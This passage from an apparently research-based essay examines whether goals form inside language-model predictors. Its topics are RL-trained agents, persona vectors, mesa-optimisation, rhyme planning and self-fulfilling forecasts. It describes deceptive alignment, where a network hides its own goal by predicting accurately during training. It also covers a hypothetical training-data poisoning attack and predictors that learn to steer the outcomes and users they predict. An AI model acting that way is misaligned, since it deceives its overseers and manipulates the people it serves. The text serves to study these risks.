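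Most of the difference arose early in the runs. The supervised version came within two actions of success in only 13.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% for the RL version. In almost all its other runs, the supervised version got stuck repeating actions that changed nothing, the same failure that Yao and colleagues saw in PaLM and that users saw in AutoGPT. When Liu and Qian started both versions from identical copies of the nearly finished games, the supervised version completed 56.5% of them and the RL version 95.7%, so RL had improved the last steps too.

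Agents trained without RL can score well above 5.8%. PaLM reached 71% in the same game with two examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, though the test conditions were somewhat different. PaLM was also a far larger model, and the supervised version in Liu and Qian's test was an intermediate stage that its developers meant to improve with RL.

RL doesn't always account for most of the gain on longer tasks either. On a version of Terminal-Bench with longer tasks, *T1* reports an average reward of 18.9 for the starting model, 23.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 27.9 after RL. Supervised fine-tuning added 4.7 points and RL added 4.3, whereas on the ordinary version RL added more than twice as much as supervised fine-tuning.

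### What remains unsettled

ReAct shows that a working loop doesn't require RL. PaLM had no RL training, but with a few examples and the results of its actions, it found ways around obstacles in a simulated house. Current evidence suggests that RL contributes much to reliability over many steps, especially by helping models recover from mistakes and avoid endless repetition. But *Agent-R²* found that supervised training had already taught its model to keep correcting errors, and that RL then made it more likely to finish, with a completion rate of 90.9%.

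It is unclear how much of RL's advantage a model could gain from better transcripts. This may depend on how many of them show an agent running into problems and recovering, since a model can't learn recovery from examples in which nothing goes wrong.

The comparisons also don't measure what earlier RL contributed. Yue and colleagues started from base models, but their models solved mathematics problems and did not act as agents. The agent studies mostly started from finished chat models, which had probably had some RL or learned from models that had, so these studies measure what more RL adds. To measure what RL adds to a model trained only to predict text, researchers would have to take a base model, fine-tune one copy on transcripts written by people, train another with RL, and give both the same long tasks.

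## Goals that could form inside a predictor during training

In the systems described so far, the goals came from people. A user typed an instruction, an engineer supplied a photograph, or the demonstrators were all driving to the same shelf. Some AI safety researchers expect that goals could also form inside a predictor during training, but they make two different claims about how. The first is that a model trained on human text represents characters who have goals, and acts one of them out when a prompt calls for it. The second is that training builds a procedure inside the network that pursues its own goal, whichever character the text is about.

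Changing the prompt helps to distinguish a model's own goal from that of a character it is acting out. Suppose a language model continues a story about a salesman who turns every conversation to insurance. If the model is only acting out the salesman, it should stop bringing up insurance when the next prompt is a recipe. If it kept bringing up insurance in recipes, tax forms and poems, and found new ways to reintroduce it whenever someone edited it out, acting out the salesman would no longer explain the behavior.

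### Characters with beliefs and aims

A model can better predict the rest of a text if it can work out the writer's beliefs and aims. Andreas (2022) demonstrates this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single writer believes.

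Suppose the sets are the same size and don't overlap, and the first four statements all come from A. An author who believes both sets would write four A statements in a row with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, so the probability that the author believes only A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/16} = \frac{16}{17} \approx 0.94.$$

The next statement then comes from A with probability 0.97. A model that ignored the author would assign this a probability of 0.5 and make larger errors.

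Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles, with no labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles the model generated, 31% fitted an author who believed only A, 33% fitted one who believed only B, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-only authors, the model produced A statements 89% of the time. The model's articles contradict one another, so the model as a whole has no consistent beliefs, but it can continue an article as an author with consistent beliefs would.

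Andreas also collects evidence from models of real text. One network, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, developed a single neuron that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed whether the network generated favourable reviews.

Andreas's evidence about aims comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the encyclopedia, because it shows only that the prompt changed the answers, and nobody located the professor's aim inside the network. Andreas describes the findings as narrow slices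 of belief and intention, useful for particular tasks.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model keeps a range of possible characters open, which each new line of text narrows, rather than settling on one in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person has it generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never picked one.

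"Role play with large language models" concludes that the characters a model generates can appear to have goals, but that the model itself has none, "not even simulated versions". The paper bases this conclusion on how people train and sample from language models. It does not examine the inside of a network, so it cannot rule out that goals form there during training.

They also point out that whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing matters less once the text has effects. If a prompt casts the model as a rogue AI and the model writes a command to send a threatening email, a scaffold that carries out its commands will send the email in either case.

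A model's own output could also cue such a character. Paul Christiano has described a hypothetical attacker who publishes software repositories containing records of an agent exploiting that software. Before each record, the attacker places a long stretch of unusually predictable text, which language models tend to produce and people rarely do. A model trained on these repositories might start imitating the agent after generating enough text of its own.

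### Evidence from models before any RL

A base model is the best test of whether text prediction alone produces characters with goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the start of a story in which Linda wants David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, the model wrote a continuation in which David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. The story makes sense only if David's action fits both what he wants and what Linda doesn't know.

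One story is an anecdote, but Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four character traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. For the trait "evil", they wrote a description of someone called Alex who intends to cause harm, and another of a harmless Alex. The model continued stories about each. A second AI model scored the continuations, and the team kept those that were coherent and in character. They then computed

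$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-},$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average internal activation while the model wrote about the harmful Alex, and $\bar h^{-}$ the average for the harmless one. Adding a multiple of this "persona vector" $v$ to the activations while the model generates other text makes that text more malicious.

A usable vector existed after 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which the model only predicts text. The effect for "evil" levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining also changed the output of the finished chat model, so later training had not replaced them. Training on pairs of better and worse answers produced most of the reduction in "evil" and sycophancy, and the final RL stage reduced them only slightly further.

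RL therefore did not create these traits. But a persona vector captures a tendency to write in a certain way, and a tendency to write cruel sentences is very different from a tendency to work around obstacles in order to hurt someone. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) has the same limit. It found that base models encode emotional content in text as accurately as models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but a model can represent anger without being disposed to take revenge. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the people in their data, though it gives a good reason to expect this. A speaker's values stay the same from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the text easier to predict.

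PaLM's performance in the ReAct experiments is still the better evidence for behaviour that adapts to obstacles. Newer base models are harder to interpret because their training text includes the output of earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues note that information about those chatbots seems to influence the characters that current assistants play. A base model could therefore copy persistence that RL produced in another company's earlier chatbot.

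### The argument for a goal of the network's own

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues explain how training might produce more than imitation. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is also a search, for weights that give a low error, and the network's objective may differ from the training objective. Christiano has applied similar reasoning to predictors.

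1. A predictor has limited computation, so to predict well it must in effect choose what to work out and what to store for later.
2. Across very varied inputs, one good way to make such choices is to predict what each option would lead to and compare the results.
3. Training strengthens whatever lowers the error, so it will tend to build a procedure that chooses by consequences.
4. Training checks only the outputs, so the procedure may end up aiming at something other than accurate prediction.

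A predictor's choices about what to compute may not be real choices. A transformer runs the same layers in the same order for every token, and its weights fix how each layer selects information from earlier in the text. Similarly, a coin-sorting machine sends every coin down the right chute without considering the alternatives. A model has more room for real choice when it writes out its reasoning before answering, because what it writes determines what it works on next.

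Comparing consequences also takes a lot of computation. Andreas notes that planning programs often search through branching possibilities with no fixed limit on the computation, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do in general. Shortcuts can also work well. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached grandmaster level at fast chess by rating each move directly, with no search in the program around it. Christiano expects only that, in the limit, looking ahead will be worthwhile for some choices, since rules learned for familiar inputs may fail on new ones.

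Even if a planning procedure would predict better, training may not reach it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the error, and a partly built planner may not improve predictions at all. Hubinger and colleagues reply that training seems to favour compact solutions, and that one general search procedure may take up less of a network than thousands of special rules. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish which compact solution training will find. Christiano accepts that a concrete account would have to describe perhaps billions of separate pieces working together and show how gradient descent put them in place.

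The clearest evidence that a system can learn a different aim from the one it was trained for comes from RL. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a game that rewarded a system for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when there were more keys than boxes, the trained system still competently collected keys it had no use for. A predictor gets much more detailed correction, because training compares its output with the actual text at every token. Training therefore pushes against any aim that makes a prediction worse, but not against one that makes no difference on the training data, which could show up later on unfamiliar inputs.

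All four steps could hold, however, without giving the network a goal in the world. Christiano's argument concerns consequences for a computation, such as whether working out a character's age now will help predict a later sentence. A weather model can simulate tomorrow's rain without favouring a dry day. Ngo and colleagues require more for what they call planning towards internally represented goals. The network must represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours. They leave open whether supervised or self-supervised training alone could produce this, and cite Andreas as evidence that it could. But his evidence concerns the goals of characters, which change with the prompt.

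Even if a network learns to look ahead, nothing in ordinary pretraining pushes it towards a goal in the world. The next word is already in the data, so the network's outputs can't change it, and influencing events never lowers the error. Deployment differs because people then act on the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a goal in the world could survive training, through what they call deceptive alignment. A network that already had such a goal, and represented the fact that it was in training, might predict accurately because poor predictions would lead training to change the goal. Deceptive alignment doesn't explain how the goal first formed, which is harder to explain for a model trained only to predict.

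### A learning procedure inside a transformer

Experiments have confirmed one part of the argument, that training can produce an optimisation procedure nobody programmed. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Each prompt gave the network pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that followed a hidden linear rule, then a new $x$, and the network had to predict $y$. The rule changed with every prompt, so the network could not store it in its weights.

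One way to solve such a problem is to start from the rule $y = wx$ with $w = 0$ and take a single step of gradient descent on half the average squared error over the $N$ examples. With step size $\eta$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i x).$$

A simplified transformer layer can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new input $x$ by each earlier input $x_i$, weights the earlier answers $y_i$ by these products, and adds them up. For the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and a new input of 4, the sum is 112. Multiplying by a step size of 3/14 and dividing by the number of examples, 3, gives a prediction of 8, the correct answer.

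The team trained such layers on many random problems, with several numbers in each input, and found that their predictions were almost identical to those of layers whose weights had been set by hand to perform the gradient step. In a second paper that year, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues found similar procedures in transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models are trained.

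These networks reduce the error on examples in the prompt. That objective concerns nothing outside the calculation, and reducing the error makes the prediction accurate, so the networks don't support the step about a different aim. It is also unclear whether they fit Hubinger's definition, since a layer that applies one formula never compares candidate answers. They do refute the objection that a network trained to predict can contain only stored patterns.

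### Preparing for words to come

Text prediction could also teach a model to prepare for words further ahead. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish two ways a model's state at one word can help with later ones. The model might do extra work now that is useful only later, which they call pre-caching. Or it might leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that the information that best predicts the next word is also useful for later words, without any special preparation.

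The researchers tested this by changing the training. Ordinarily, an error at word 50 also adjusts the network's computations at words 1 to 49, so training can teach it to prepare for later words. In "myopic" training, the researchers blocked that signal, so the computations at each word were adjusted only by the error in predicting the next one. A model that depends on preparation should do clearly worse after myopic training.

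Ordinary training produced pre-caching on an artificial task that required early preparation. On natural text, ordinary training did only slightly better than myopic training. A model the size of GPT-2's smallest version had an average error of about 3.3 after ordinary training and 3.4 after myopic training, compared with about 5.3 for a version that could see only the current word. The model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier words without being trained to prepare for later ones, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation better. However, larger models pre-cached more, so results from small models may understate how much the largest ones do.

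*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a clearer case of planning, in rhyme. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote one ending in "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model used the inserted word in its line about 70% of the time.

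This comes close to passing the working test for goal-directedness, because when the researchers blocked one way of reaching a rhyme, the model used another. It also comes close to meeting the definition by Ngo and colleagues, if we count the last word of a line as an outcome and the words before it as the plan. But the outcome is a feature of the text, and the couplet in the prompt sets it, so the model doesn't aim for a rhyme when the next prompt doesn't call for one.

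Anthropic had also fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone produces this planning. Pretraining could well have produced it, since poems are common in the training text and a model that plans its rhymes in advance will predict them better. Fine-tuning on whole answers could equally have strengthened the planning.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Researchers can also measure goal-directedness from behaviour. A low score on a task doesn't tell us whether a model was unable to do better or didn't use what it could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as

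$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the best result possible with the model's own abilities. If random choices built a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities 17 cm, and the model itself 16.5 cm, its score would be 0.75. The graded measure by MacDermott and colleagues had no such correction for ability.

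To estimate $R^*$, the team tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower using two of the three, four or five blocks available. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen. The team first recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

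The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every model took fewer readings when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did not use its abilities fully.

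The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and that order largely matched the results of a separate test in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could give up or rebuild. This consistency suggests that the measure reflects a property of the models rather than of one task. But persistence can be misleading, since some of the weaker models took many readings only because they were stuck repeating the same command.

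All eight models had been fine-tuned, and the score measures only how strongly they pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues any goal weakly or that it pursues a different goal strongly.

### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

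A model can also fail because it has misread the situation. A driver with an old map who heads for a closed bridge is still trying to cross the river. To check for this, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined behaviour and internal representations together in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had been through RL. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

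The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. But when the team removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

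The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model's position and the goal near the right spot, but it was poor at locating walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four directions on an open grid often lead closer to the goal. Still, the result supports the idea that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

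Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. After the reasoning, its accuracy on the next move rose from 42% to 66%, but it was less accurate on sequences of five or more moves.

However, a probe shows only that a network contains information, not that the network uses it. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the map probe had read, had no effect. The experiment thus supports the first two conditions in Ngo and colleagues' definition (that a network represents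 outcomes and plans) better than the third (that it consistently uses them to choose).

### Where a measured goal came from

Neither measurement can show how a model acquired a goal, because in both the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt and the models had been through several kinds of training. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key because keys are associated with progress in the games described in its training text. The system in the boxes-and-keys game also collected keys it didn't need, but RL caused it to do so. We could not tell from the behaviour alone which kind of training had produced it.

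Marks and colleagues compared the same model before and after a stage of training. In their prompts, a person says that a coin toss will decide between two tasks for the assistant, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to favour and one that it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the person's sentence and so supply the result of the toss. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant poisoning a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The same tilt towards the favoured task appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

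The preference therefore entered after pretraining, though the comparison doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning or RL was responsible. The result is also odd if models only act out characters, because the assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues describe a range of explanations, from an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. In between, the network may have learned a simple rule for switching between characters. For example, if developers trained a model to hold users' attention, it might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, and so pursue attention even though no single character wanted it.

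They don't think the evidence settles the matter, but another of their observations counts against the idea that the model's behavior is a mask for an agent with its own agenda. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model would. An agent with its own agenda could have used the missing formatting as a chance to pursue it.

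The base model's even split shows only that it lacked the particular preferences tested. The ten tasks in the test were chosen because the finished model had a preference for or against them, so the test would not have detected a goal unrelated to those preferences.

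## Predictors whose outputs change what they predict

After training, when people act on a predictor's outputs, those outputs can change the events it predicts. For example, if a trusted newspaper reports that a bank will probably run out of cash, customers may well withdraw their savings, and the bank may run out of cash because of the report. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) notes that icebergs, by contrast, do not respond to a captain's warning.

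Predictors whose outputs change what they predict can also show goal-directed behaviour without any planning inside the network. If developers keep whichever predictor had the smallest errors, they may select one whose outputs make events easier to predict.

### Forecasts that are right once announced

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

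Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let $f(p)$ be the event's probability after the announcement. The forecast is right if $f(p) = p$, and such a $p$ is called a fixed point.

There can be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that are correct once announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Under the paper's invented formula, announcing 50% leads to a true probability of 47.6%, and announcing 70% leads to 71.8%. Only 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the rate of bank runs that followed the last one, it ends up at 10% when it starts below 60% and at 90% when it starts above 60%.

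A newspaper that has settled on 90% would find nothing wrong in its records, since bank runs happen as often as it forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes the general case, in which the data that such a predictor brings about cannot refute it. We therefore can't tell from the newspaper's accuracy whether it has settled on the harmless forecast or the disastrous one.

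There can also be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of policy makers who order social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 infections above 50%. If distancing always works and infections always spread without it, a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong. The paper's remedy is to announce a separate forecast for each policy, in this case many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts stay correct whichever policy they lead to.

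### When the accurate forecast has the largest error

Suppose that after an announcement of $p$, the event happens with probability $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The expected squared error is

$$E(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2.$$

| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
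| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The only accurate announcement, 0.5, has the largest expected error of all. The reason is easier to see if we write the same error as

$$E(p) = (p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p)).$$

The first term measures the error in the announced probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event is, which is greatest when its actual probability is 0.5. An announcement of 0.5 scores 0 on the first term and 0.25 on the second. An announcement of 0 makes the event's actual probability 0.1, so the first term rises to only 0.01 while the second falls to 0.09.

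Repeatedly retraining the model on the results leads to the accurate forecast. If the first forecast is 0.2, the event happens 26% of the time, and a model fitted to those results forecasts 0.26. The next round gives 0.308. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the forecast reaches about 0.47 after ten rounds and converges to 0.5.

Now suppose that developers deploy several versions, each in a different town, and keep the one with the smallest error. A version that announces 0.2 has an expected error of 0.196, and one that announces 0.1 has 0.154. The developers keep the second, try small variations on it and compare again. Over many rounds the announcement moves to 0, or to 1 if it started above 0.5, even if no version represents its own influence on the outcome.

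At 0.2, the two procedures therefore push in opposite directions. Fitting treats the results as fixed, so it can reduce the error only by moving towards 0.26. Selection compares results that the versions helped cause, so it rewards a version for making its town more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues define the two end points for any model with parameters $\theta$ and error $\ell$. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data $Z$ that follows from deploying the model. A model is performatively stable if

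$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

and performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

In the first definition, the data stay fixed while we compare models, but in the second they change with the model. In the example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

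Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when this influence is weak enough. With suitable numbers, their coin-tossing example gives $f(p) = 0.65 + 0.1p$. The accurate announcement is then 0.722, but the announcement with the smallest error is 0.75, which makes the true probability 0.725. Steering still reduces the error, but it distorts the forecast by only 2.5 percentage points.

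### Can a better scoring rule help?

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true estimate. The logarithmic error used to train language models is also strictly proper. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does, but in the example above the forecaster still scores better by steering the outcome. Announcing about 0.04 or 0.96 gives the lowest expected error, 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the accurate announcement.

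Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. When they drew the function $f$ at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast was almost never accurate, unless it gave some outcome a probability of exactly 0. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

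For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. But the rule must then penalize a mistake near one probability exponentially more than the same mistake near another, so a model trained with it might predict badly wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small.

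Their alternative keeps the rule but changes the training algorithm, which holds the results of the last announcement fixed while it adjusts the next one, as retraining does. This leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, but the starting point determines which fixed point the system reaches, as with the newspaper. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes having several predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

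These proofs concern a forecaster that already maximises its score. Whether a training method would find the same strategy is a question for experiments.

### How an outer loop exposed the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a predictor that consisted of only two adjustable numbers, its predictions for two random quantities. Both quantities averaged zero, so the intended answer was to predict zero for each. But if the prediction for one quantity was above 0.5, the other quantity became exactly zero in the next round, which made it easy to predict.

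Suppose both quantities normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Setting the lever just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error on its own quantity but removes the error of 1 on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never settled on predictions above 0.5, which would have made the next round easier. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and in that round a prediction above 0.5 only increases the error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop in which many learners train in parallel. At intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. The error measure stayed the same, but learners now often settled above 0.5,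 especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that drifted above 0.5 made its next round easier, so its error fell and the program copied it.

This happened even when the program replaced learners after every round, which seems too soon for any of them to benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner with a high prediction now probably had one in the previous round too, so it is more likely to face the easy version of the task.

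The result counts against a hope expressed in the comments on Rohin Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. A reader there proposes an oracle (a system that only answers questions) that never models the effects of its own answers, and argues that it could therefore never be deceptive or manipulative. A predictor made of two numbers has no model of anything, yet selection turned it into one that altered its own data. It didn't deceive anyone, but it shows that a system can influence what it predicts without planning to.

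The two numbers are still not an agent. If the experimenters froze them and reversed the lever, so that only predictions below −0.5 helped, the numbers would not change. But if the outer loop kept running, it would tend to find and copy learners that make such predictions. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, the agent is therefore the training process.

Training can expose such an incentive even without an outer loop. In a related game, Krueger and colleagues used an RL method set to value only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it still kept choosing an action that lowered its immediate reward and brought a benefit only in the next round.

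Another experiment simulated a news service in which a small network predicted which type of article a user would click. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Because both effects were built into the simulation, users' interests and the mix of users were certain to change somewhat. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and often only one type of user remained. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training produced more change than training without it, but only among networks that were right more than 60% of the time. This suggests that less accurate networks could not exploit the incentive to change their users.

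Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that uses the lever performs worse for doing so, and the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so using the lever gives no advantage when learners are compared. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although in one setting learners still chose the unwanted action up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

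### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published the online story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a prediction machine whose answers affect the world. In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would not produce self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He compares it with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overpriced. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell and so become false, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. That check is an extra step, because a predictor computes its answer from data that don't yet include the answer.

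Evan Hubinger (evhub) replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor with enough data about itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to describe how it makes them, rather than storing its method twice. Such a model would in effect identify itself in its picture of the world. Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model being trained. Neither offered an experiment, so this part of the debate remains conjecture.

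Lukas Finnveden thought much of the disagreement was about how the machine is trained. If the data consist of past situations and their outcomes, he agreed with Maxwell, because no prediction can affect them. If the machine makes a prediction, waits for the outcome and learns from its error, he expected training to favour versions that make self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell said this sounded like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that developers might believe they were doing supervised learning when they were closer to reinforcement learning.

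The forecast example supports each of them for a different procedure. Finnveden noted that gradient descent treats the data as constant, and in the example it settles on a forecast of 0.5. His clearer case was an algorithm that tries changes and keeps the ones that work, and this algorithm does learn to steer. But in the example it doesn't end at the self-fulfilling prophecy he expected, because announcements of 0 and 1 are both wrong by ten points. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* allows for this, and warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if they never reach a fixed point.

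Fitting alone can also lead to strong self-fulfilling prophecies, as Vanessa Kosoy showed in the same discussion. In her model, a machine predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A follows 99% of the time. If it predicts B, B always follows. The machine estimates how often B happens, as if its predictions had no influence, and predicts B that often. If it predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so its estimate rises slightly, and keeps rising until the machine always predicts B. The process ends with the prediction that fulfils itself most reliably, even though nothing in it rewards influence.

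Demski described a human version, in which someone keeps asking the machine what they will do and tends to follow the answer. This makes their behaviour more regular and so easier to predict. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports something similar in an experiment with 201 people. In each of five rounds, they chose to take one box or two, then saw what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly, entirely because people changed their choices to match. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about the same.

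### Where selection can enter unnoticed

Companies often compare two versions of a product by giving each to a separate group of users. If a company tests a predictor this way and keeps the version with the smaller error, it repeats the selection in the forecast example, provided that each version affects the users it is scored on. This creates a feedback loop and favors versions that make their users easier to predict. Each comparison chooses between only two versions, so a large effect would take many rounds. The company could avoid the problem by scoring both versions on the same events, because a version that made those events more predictable would then reduce the other version's error too. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simulation with populations of learners. It is conjecture that ordinary product tests have already produced predictors that steer their users.

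Tuning a model on user engagement directly selects for influence, because clicks and viewing time are effects of what the model shows people. Developers may intend the model to find articles that suit its readers, but it can also score well by changing what readers want, and the number of clicks doesn't distinguish the two. Similarly, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that RL from human feedback rewards a language model's outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. Their design would prevent the results of deployment from affecting the model's updates or the choice of later models. Fitting a model only to past clicks does not reward influence, although those clicks may reflect what an earlier model showed people.

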